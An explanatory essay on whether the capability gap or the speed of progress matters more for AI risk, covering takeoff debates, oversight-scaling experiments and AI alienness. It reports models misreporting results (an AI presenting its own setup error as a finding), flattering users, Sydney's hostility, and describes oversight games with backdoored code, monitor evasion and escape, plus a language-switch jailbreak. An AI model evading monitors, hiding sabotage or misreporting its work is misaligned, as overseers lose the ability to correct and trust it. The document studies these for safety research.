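# Does the intelligence gap or the speed of AI progress matter more for AI risk, and what is wrong with calling that progress exponential?

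## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would make an advanced system dangerous. Some think a system could defeat any attempt to correct it if it were far more intelligent than the people in charge of it and had different aims. Others think the speed of progress also matters, because people who spend years with weaker systems may learn how to handle stronger ones. The answer matters to lawmakers because a cap on how capable AI may become is a different rule from a limit on how quickly it may improve.

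Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known defenders of the view that speed hardly matters. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI far smarter than humans would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that their argument only requires AIs to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think it makes little difference how long that takes. Clara Collier disagreed in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, arguing that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will get more than one shot at making AI safe. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection, quoted by Rob Bensinger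 of MIRI in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans would first align a system slightly below their own level, then use its help to align the next one, and repeat the process with more capable systems.

A second dispute concerns the word "exponential". Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so the doubling time stays fixed. People use the word both to alarm and to reassure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to bacteria that double every hour, which take a day or two to become visible in a dish and only hours more to cover it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same idea to reassure readers in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, where he says that progress feels steep from inside but is "one smooth curve". Sceptics say the word is a poor guide to where AI is going, because the shape of a curve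 depends on what one measures and because trends change. A 2026 position paper, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, denies that the data support exponential growth even over short periods. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, warned against the opposite error of assuming that growth is about to flatten. He argued that every exponential flattens eventually, but seldom just when someone is analysing it.

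### Basic terms

*Capability* is what an AI system can achieve, on a stated set of tasks or in general. An *overseer* is whoever checks and corrects the system, whether a person, an institution, or people helped by other AI systems. The *capability gap* is the difference between what an AI system and its overseers can achieve at a given moment. *Alienness* is how far a system's ways of thinking and its aims differ from human ones, whatever its capability.

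A *superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reserves the label "strong" for an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

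The *gap thesis* is the view that the capability gap and alienness determine how dangerous AI is, and that the speed of reaching them does not. *Gradualism* is the view that slow or continuous progress lets people learn from weaker systems how to handle stronger ones.

### Level, gap, growth, and change in growth

"AI is advancing fast" can refer to at least four different quantities, and much of the confusion comes from switching between them without noticing. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single scale measured general ability and the overseers scored 100. Two AI systems also start at 100 and improve for three years.

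| Year | Overseers | System A | A's growth that year | System B | B's growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20% | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 144 | 20% | 132 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 173 | 20% | 172 | 30% |

Both systems end at a level of about 172, with a gap of about 72 points to their overseers. But in the last year A improved by 20% and B by 30%. A's growth rate stayed constant over the three years, while B's rose by ten percentage points a year. A therefore grew exponentially, with a fixed doubling time of 3.8 years. B's growth was *superexponential*, meaning that its doubling time kept shrinking, from 7.3 years at the first year's rate to 2.6 years at the third year's rate.

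If the overseers get better tools in year 3 and score 150, the gap falls to about 22 points, although neither AI has changed. A gained 20 points in its first year and 29 in its third, while its growth rate stayed the same. Someone who says that progress is "speeding up" could mean that the yearly gain in points is rising or that the growth rate is rising, and both readings are natural.

### Slow, fast and continuous

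Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and developers time to test each system before a stronger one arrives.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett's survey of the field's usage, calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress. A discontinuity is an advance well above that trend, and its size is the number of years of ordinary progress it skips. If a score has been rising by one point a year and a new system adds ten points at once, the jump is a ten-year discontinuity. Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends on which past period one extrapolates from.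 Someone who extrapolated the technology of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s, so even the Industrial Revolution can look like a discontinuity.

A continuous takeoff can still be fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model Alexander was discussing, predicted about three years between AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. People had been calling that sort of path a "slow takeoff". But a smooth path may well reach advanced AI sooner than one with a sharp jump, as the blogger Raemon argued in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*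 (2024). On a smooth path, useful AI contributes to AI research all along the way, whereas before a sharp jump hardly anyone makes serious use of AI to build AI.

### From the 2008 debate to Christiano's test

In late 2008, long before today's chatbots, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff online. They argued about whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve themselves very quickly, a process nicknamed "foom". MIRI later published the posts, with the transcript of a 2011 debate in person, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky expected the rise from human-like AI to superintelligence to take somewhere between a few hours and a few years, as Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions and no single moment of arrival. Barnett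 points out that Hanson still thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but Hanson denied that one project would outrun the rest of the world.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the gradualist view in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Its main argument is that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already transform the world. To make the claim checkable, Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year interval in which it doubles. If either condition fails, takeoff is fast.

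Output that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year if growth is steady. World output now doubles in roughly 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. The test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. It includes no date and no estimate of how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. Barnett notes that it also allows for "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

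History mostly fits the slow pattern. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for cases where output doubled over some period without having earlier doubled within four times that period. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution counts as slow. The records for the older case are very sparse.

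Output is an awkward measure of AI progress, though, because a sector that starts tiny can grow very fast for years before it noticeably affects the total. Christiano illustrated this with a simple model in a reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can fully replace human labour, so that world output is the sum of human and AI output. Human output stays at 1, while AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output reaches 1, and takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81. The total therefore rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and even slight growth in human output would make that more than a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

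If AI output instead quadruples each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 0.5, and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. The total grew by only half over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. The test measures something real about the economy, but because its result changes between tripling and quadrupling, it is a weak way to distinguish smooth growth from abrupt growth.

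Christiano's own odds reflect this. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance when the two men debated, and raised that to 40–50% in the reply. Nearly all of that probability was for takeoffs close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to a truly sudden leap.

### The 2021 exchange and after

Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's essay point by point in September 2021, and the two then argued directly. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's account of the fast-takeoff view, in which economic growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without pausing at 30%. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5% until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep useful AI from showing up in economic statistics, but a dangerous AI wouldn't need anyone's permission to act.

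Yudkowsky granted that every breakthrough has a precursor. An hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, the uranium pile was very close to sustaining one. But he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than a tenth of the effect. Alexander gives a hypothetical example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the growth rate is the same. Christiano answered that AI developers optimise for usefulness, which evolution did not do when it produced chimpanzees and then humans, so usefulness itself should rise in steps that people can see.

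The exchange settled little. Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden death, and, as Alexander put it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead." Both sides agreed that the answer mattered a lot. A gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and to win governments' support, while a sudden one would require researchers to have a working theory of alignment beforehand, without trial and error.

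The 2025 book marks a notable turn in the debate because Yudkowsky and Soares now present the danger as independent of takeoff speed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, considers this one of the most useful things in the book. Harms also says that going slowly is broadly helpful, so defenders of the gap thesis think extra time has some value but is very unlikely to be enough. Collier later withdrew the review's strongest wording but still held that the book's story makes sense only if the first dangerous AI differs radically from the systems before it.

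### Why the two claims are independent

The gap thesis and the complaint about "exponential" are separate claims, though they often appear together. In year 3 of the table above, the two systems are equally alien and both are 72 points ahead of their overseers, so a defender of the gap thesis judges them about equally dangerous. The columns of percentages show that growth was exponential for A but not for B. Judging how dangerous the systems are doesn't settle whether their growth was exponential, or the reverse.

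People combine these views differently. Bensinger accepts both claims, holding that slower progress would not change the book's thesis and that a trend line typically helps for a few years until something changes and a new one fits better. Collier rejects the gap thesis and puts a good deal of trust in smooth trends, citing the predictable scaling laws of recent AI. MacAskill thinks that speed matters a great deal and that the present rate will not last. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in a single year. It is also coherent to accept the gap thesis and fully trust the exponential. Someone who did would expect the dangerous gap to arrive when the trend line implies, but would not find that predictability reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares come near this view when they grant that one well-known measure, the length of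 tasks that AIs can complete, has followed a roughly exponential curve, but they doubt that such a curve will keep progress predictable.

The claims overlap on timing. Someone who accepts the gap thesis still needs a forecast of growth to estimate when a given gap will open. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the possibility of a fast takeoff only to argue for acting early, since there may be very little time left once an AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task. Their case that superintelligence would be fatal does not rely on a fast takeoff.

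## What it means for an AI to be smarter than its overseers

If takeoff speed is set aside, the gap thesis rests largely on the difference in capability between an AI and its overseers, which depends on the overseers as well as the AI. Discussions of AI risk tend to describe the AI in detail but refer to the overseers only as "humans". The same AI could be far more capable than one tired reviewer but roughly level with a security department that has months to spare and other AI systems to help it.

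### Whose ability counts

Stating a capability gap precisely requires specifying the tasks, how they are scored, the date, and the overseer's time and tools. A programmer with ten minutes to review a software change is a weaker overseer than the same programmer with a week. An institution can do better than any of its members by giving each part of a job to a specialist and having people check one another's work. Overseers can also become more capable by using AI assistants that they have good reason to trust.

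MacAskill and MIRI disagree partly because they focus on different gaps. In MacAskill's step-by-step plan, the gap that matters is between each AI system and the next, and it could stay small throughout. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with the gap between a superintelligence and people, which grows with every step.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps non-experts judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and the non-experts picked the one they believed before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve under consultancy, where a single copy argued for one answer and took the judge's questions (51.3% before and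 48.8% after). Groups that decided by weighted vote went from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are modest. Random guessing between two statements is right 50% of the time, and a lone judge who had read a debate did less than eight percentage points better. Groups gained about 19 points and lone judges about 16, so most of the improvement seems to come from hearing both sides, and little from having more judges. Discussion could also do harm in panels of similar judges, where minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. Diverse panels showed the reverse.

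### Elo ratings

Chess has a well-tested way to turn a difference in ability into a prediction. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If the opponent is D points ahead, a player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two equal players can each expect 50%. A player who is 200 points behind can expect 24%, and one who is 400 points behind can expect 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At 800 points the figure is 1/101, about 1%. The number 400 is only a convention from chess.

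The formula does not include time. A player who is 400 points behind has an expected score of 9%, whether the deficit opened in a month or over a decade. This is the gap thesis in its simplest form. However, the formula takes D as given, and someone who has had a decade to prepare may have a smaller D (see "How speed can change the size of the gap").

An Elo rating also predicts results only in the kind of contest that produced it. We can infer little about who would win at poker from a 400-point lead at chess. Using Elo to study oversight therefore requires ratings for oversight itself and some way to link them to general ability.

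### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies *scalable oversight*, meaning methods by which weaker overseers, in this case weaker AI systems, supervise stronger ones. It treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", who tries to catch or stop something, and a "Houdini", who tries to get away with it. Over a dozen language models played both roles against one another. Engels and colleagues used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

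The researchers proposed that skill at a particular game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some threshold, a player is so bad at the game that small improvements in general ability make no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Above it, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. Beyond a second threshold, the player has mastered the game and more general ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, however clever they are. The researchers tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings followed the flat, rising, flat pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

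The slope of the rising stretch determines how much a general advantage helps in a given game. If each general point adds half a point of skill for both sides, a general lead of 400 becomes a lead of 200 in the game. The overseer's chance of winning is then 24%, not the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a lead of 400. The two roles can also have different slopes and starting levels, so it would be a mistake to put the general gap straight into the formula.

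Engels and colleagues then measured the slopes in four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 general points ahead.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of higher general ability | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find one secret killer among six players | Both improve, the killer's hunters faster | 13.5% |
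| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Saboteurs improve much faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other three games, mostly because of how it is scored. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore less than two points better than guessing. The slopes are more encouraging. More able judges were right more often, while more able debaters were no harder to judge, perhaps because each faced an equally able opponent. This pattern held on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

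In Backdoor Code, the saboteur had to alter a working program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on one input of the saboteur's choosing. A reviewer then had to notice the fault. More capable models won more often as saboteurs, but only because more of their faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to get past the reviewer than those of weaker models. The steep slope therefore reflects programming competence more than skill at deception, which makes it less alarming than it first appears.

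Overseers had the lowest success rate in Wargames, even though its slopes favoured them. In each of five simulated months, an AI and a monitor sent lists of actions to a third model, which narrated what happened and ruled at the end on whether the AI had escaped. Stronger models did no better at escaping, and Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because all the models tried roughly the same strategies. A favourable slope evidently isn't enough if the overseer starts from a low level. The researchers concluded that a good oversight method should favour the overseer at equal ability, and that extra intelligence should help the overseer more than it helps the AI.

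### Overseeing in steps

The success rates in the table already include help from intermediate AIs. In *nested* oversight, a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, much as MacAskill proposes. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For each game, Engels and colleagues picked the number of steps that made this product largest.

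A made-up example shows when the steps help. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides, and that the rules give the overseer a 400-point head start. An AI that is 800 points ahead in general ability then leads by 400 in the game, and a lone overseer succeeds 9% of the time. With three intermediate AIs spaced 200 points apart, there are four contests. In each, the overseer is 200 points behind in general ability but 200 ahead in the game, and wins 76% of the time. The chance of winning all four is 33%, still poor but much better than 9%.

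Without the head start, if the AI leads by 400 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together, so the intermediate AI lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when both slopes equal one and the two sides are evenly matched at equal ability. Their numerical results suggest that the same holds when the AI has the advantage. Small gaps between neighbours are therefore not enough for MacAskill's plan. The overseer must also have an advantage over an AI of its own level that is large enough to outweigh the risk added by each extra step.

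Repeating the oversight process adds risk too. If each full round of nested oversight fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after k rounds is (1 – p)^k. With a 10% failure rate, that chance drops below half within seven rounds. The estimated failure rates in the four games at a gap of 400 range from 48% to 91%.

I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, though this isn't a complaint about the framework.

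The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so Engels and colleagues could not observe a gap of 400. They estimated results for that gap by extending straight lines, which assumes that no ability levels off. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers prompted them to. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer, and a simulated escape is easier than a real one. All the overseers were AIs, so the experiments don't show how well people would have done.

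### Weaker judges, stronger models

Later experiments looked more closely at when a weaker judge can use outside help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model answer programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker model mark each answer as right or wrong. In one version, the stronger model argued for its answer. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The last column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones.

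| Stronger model and judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | –0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

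The critic's help did not depend on how far behind the judge was at solving the problems. It added 14 points both in the pair with the largest difference and in the pair with the smallest. In the three successful pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, judges tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and a gain of 14 points doesn't make a judge reliable. Still, the results suggest that the difference in how well two models solve problems doesn't reliably predict the difference in how well they judge solutions.

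The best form of help also depends on the judge's ability. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find an agreed chain of reasoning easier to check, while stronger judges can learn from watching the models argue.

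AI judges do not reliably benefit from debate as people did. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges without first assigning them a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. No form of group decision significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy, even with more judges, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to close the gap by adding AI overseers.

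### Doing and checking

Overseers don't need to be able to do an AI's work themselves if they can check it. A clear example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day, though nobody could have read that many pages in that time.

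The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in the library and found them identical. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

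The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that an independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Claude was helping to check Claude's work, but the checking programs determined the result, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the process.

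Understanding the proof took longer. Rubinstein's guide to it was 265 pages long in its second version, and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove. People could thus check the result and be certain it was true, even though they were far from being able to follow the argument, let alone find it themselves.

This worked because mathematicians could state exactly what they wanted. A person had to understand one short statement and trust a few well-studied programs, and a sound checker would reject a false proof however clever the AI that wrote it. There is no agreed formal statement of "this AI will behave well after release", so a checker can't yet verify a proof of it. We also can't learn anything about an AI's aims from the fact that its proof is correct.

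Software often falls in between. Tests are mechanical, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and every working fault in the Backdoor Code game had passed the program's original tests. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a compromise for ordinary questions, in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is 10% and the checks err independently, a false claim passes three of them at most one time in a thousand. Checks with a known limit are hard to find for questions about, say, a business plan.

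A competent person still has to check much of the professional work that AI does. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra set such a low text limit for the models under test that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The Epoch staff recognised the mistake because they knew how to run such an experiment. A less expert reviewer might well have accepted the finding.

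### Can one number describe the gap?

AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, which complicates any single measure of their ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmark tests into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests alone, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall ranking therefore doesn't show which model is better at software engineering, which would matter a good deal to someone overseeing a programming agent.

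A high place on the index doesn't guarantee competent work either. In November 2026, Hong described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six models did when Epoch tried them on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A month earlier, Hong and colleagues had found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65% on such tasks, though they were two points apart on the index.

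Even a 65% score is hard to interpret, because the 65% of checklist requirements that the work met may have been the easier ones. The models did better at well-defined tasks such as data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. Every piece of work would have needed to be revised or rejected if an employee had handed it in.

The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose eleven fields in which they expected the best models to be most valuable, including chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That is a sensible choice for tracking commercial value, but someone worried about loss of control would choose different tasks and might get a different ranking.

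A single number can still serve as a rough warning. At a general gap of 400, the estimated success rates were below 14% in three of the four oversight games and close to chance in the fourth. But a single number is a bad basis for deciding whether a particular system is under control. Suppose an AI is slightly behind its overseers in nine fields and far ahead in the tenth. Its average may look reassuring, but that is irrelevant if the tenth field is breaking into computers. The same lead may be harmless if the field is proving theorems that a computer can check. The gap that matters most is between the AI's ability to evade correction and the overseers' ability to notice and stop it, and a general index measures neither directly.

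Defenders of the gap thesis can fairly reply that unevenness matters less as the gap widens. A superintelligence would be better than its overseers at almost every task, so the choice of tasks would hardly affect the comparison. The main reason to doubt this is that Engels and colleagues' curve flattens at the top. In tic-tac-toe, or against a sound proof checker, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. We don't know whether manipulating people or breaking into computers has a similar ceiling, or whether any such ceiling is near human ability.

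## What it means for an AI to be alien

Overseers can know how capable an AI is without knowing what it will try to do or how it will go wrong. The gap thesis therefore also appeals to the idea that AI is alien. People who call AI alien may mean that its aims, its reasoning or its errors are unfamiliar. An AI with unfamiliar aims would pursue something no person would want, or pursue an ordinary goal to lengths no person would go to. One with unfamiliar concepts and reasoning would sort the world into different categories and reach conclusions by steps people wouldn't take. One with unfamiliar errors would fail at things people find easy and in places they wouldn't think to check.

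A system can be alien in one of these ways without the others. A chess program has a familiar aim, but may choose a move for reasons no grandmaster can reconstruct. A visitor from a distant culture may want things that puzzle their hosts, but still make common arithmetic mistakes.

### Strange and able are different things

A software copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times faster than the original would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours. Nobody could keep up with it, but it wouldn't be alien at all. Its overseers would know what boredom, ambition and resentment do to people, and could guess what might tempt it to lie. A delivery program that sent every parcel weighing exactly 3.1 kilograms to the wrong town, for no reason anyone could find, would be very strange. But it would do little harm, because the staff could test it as often as they liked and switch it off.

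A system that is both capable and strange would be the hardest to oversee. Overseers know what to look for in the fast copy, and they can run it for a minute at a time while they catch up. They don't know what to look for in the delivery program, but they can keep testing until they find out. Neither remedy works well on a system that outperforms its overseers and has aims they can't guess, since it may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Overseers also lose a shortcut they use to predict one another. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of their book's online supplement, that people predict other people by using their own brains as a template, which works because all human brains share the same basic structure.

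A familiar mind can still be dangerous. A fast copy of a ruthless person could do more damage than a strange system with modest aims. Familiarity helps overseers anticipate a system's behaviour, but it doesn't make the system's aims good or slow the system down.

### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to be alien because of how developers make it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they say AI research began as a search for the principles of intelligence, much as aeronautical engineers look for the shapes that make good wings. When the search stalled, researchers turned to a method that doesn't require such principles. They choose a network's layout, its training data and a way of scoring its output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network until it scores well. The book describes this as growing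 an AI rather than crafting it.

Training scores only an AI's behaviour, and nobody writes its aims in directly. Suppose one AI wants to help its users and another wants them to press a button marked "helpful". During training, helping is the surest way to get the button pressed, so both AIs get the same scores and training doesn't favour the helper. But once the button-seeker can trick users or press the button itself, the two behave very differently. Greater ability can therefore widen the difference by giving the AIs options they didn't have in training. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a remark in which Yudkowsky expects training to get some of an AI's values roughly right for situations like those it trained on, but expects the outcome that best satisfies those values to be far from what the developers hoped for.

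The book makes a similar argument about concepts. Passages quoted in an online discussion with Clara Collier describe a fictional AI called Sable, which reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. Its developers rely on alarms that react to forbidden thoughts. The book compares these to an alarm that reacts to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. That alarm might work in both English and Spanish, but it would miss someone who had started thinking about electricity and air pressure. A more capable AI may likewise develop better concepts that its monitors fail to detect.

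The book also gives a real example. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training more easily by asking in Portuguese. A participant in the same discussion thought the problem could arise even if an AI reasoned entirely in English. If it developed a sense of humour, a humourless overseer might not notice that its words had changed meaning.

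### What human text might teach an AI

Collier objects that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that engineers would write AIs by hand, so the conclusion can't depend on AIs being grown. Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the older argument was that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand or devise a process that would arrive at them. If Harms is right, growing AIs is just one way to end up with systems whose values nobody knows how to set.

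Collier's more important objection is that growing an AI from human text may make it less alien, because the text carries human values and ways of thinking. The failures seen so far also had understandable causes. Chatbots flatter their users, sometimes into dependency or even psychosis, because flattery increases engagement, which is profitable. "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and then showed what looked like jealous rage. Collier finds jealousy understandable, and adds that developers have largely dealt with the problem. At the time of the review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

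Harms doubts that Collier can know Sydney's motives, or that Sydney had any. The flattery example has a similar weakness, because engagement explains why a company's training produced a flattering chatbot but not what the chatbot was aiming at, if anything. Still, an overseer can use this explanation to predict some of the ways a model will misbehave by looking at what its training rewards.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about human text with an analogy. An excellent actress can learn to predict what each drunk in a bar will say without becoming drunk herself. If she did get drunk, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse one drunk with another. Likewise, they argue, an AI trained to predict angry people needn't be angry, and when it speaks kindly we see only a mask. An AI also can't predict people by using itself as a template, as another person would, because it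 starts out with nothing like a human mind.

The analogy shows that familiar behaviour needn't come from familiar workings, but it is less convincing as evidence that an AI's workings are strange. Although the actress stays sober, she needs to understand drunkenness well, and an AI that predicts people well may need many of their concepts even if it has none of their feelings. The actress also has a life and wishes outside the bar. The analogy assumes that there is somebody behind an AI's mask too, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

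### Concepts: partly shared

Some evidence suggests that models' concepts come closer to ours as the models improve. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), researchers scanned one speaker's brain as the speaker told eight stories, then scanned 22 listeners as they heard the recordings. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten qualities, such as space, causality and emotion. The researchers used each set of ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity would follow the speaker's.

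The models' ratings predicted brain patterns about as well as people's did. Larger models also organised the ten qualities more like people do, although size explained only 16% of the variation in that similarity. The brain patterns predicted from human and model ratings differed most for animacy, emotion and socialness. For emotion and animacy, larger models' ratings of individual words weren't significantly closer to people's than smaller models' were. These differences are worrying because overseers would particularly want an AI to share our understanding of living things and their feelings.

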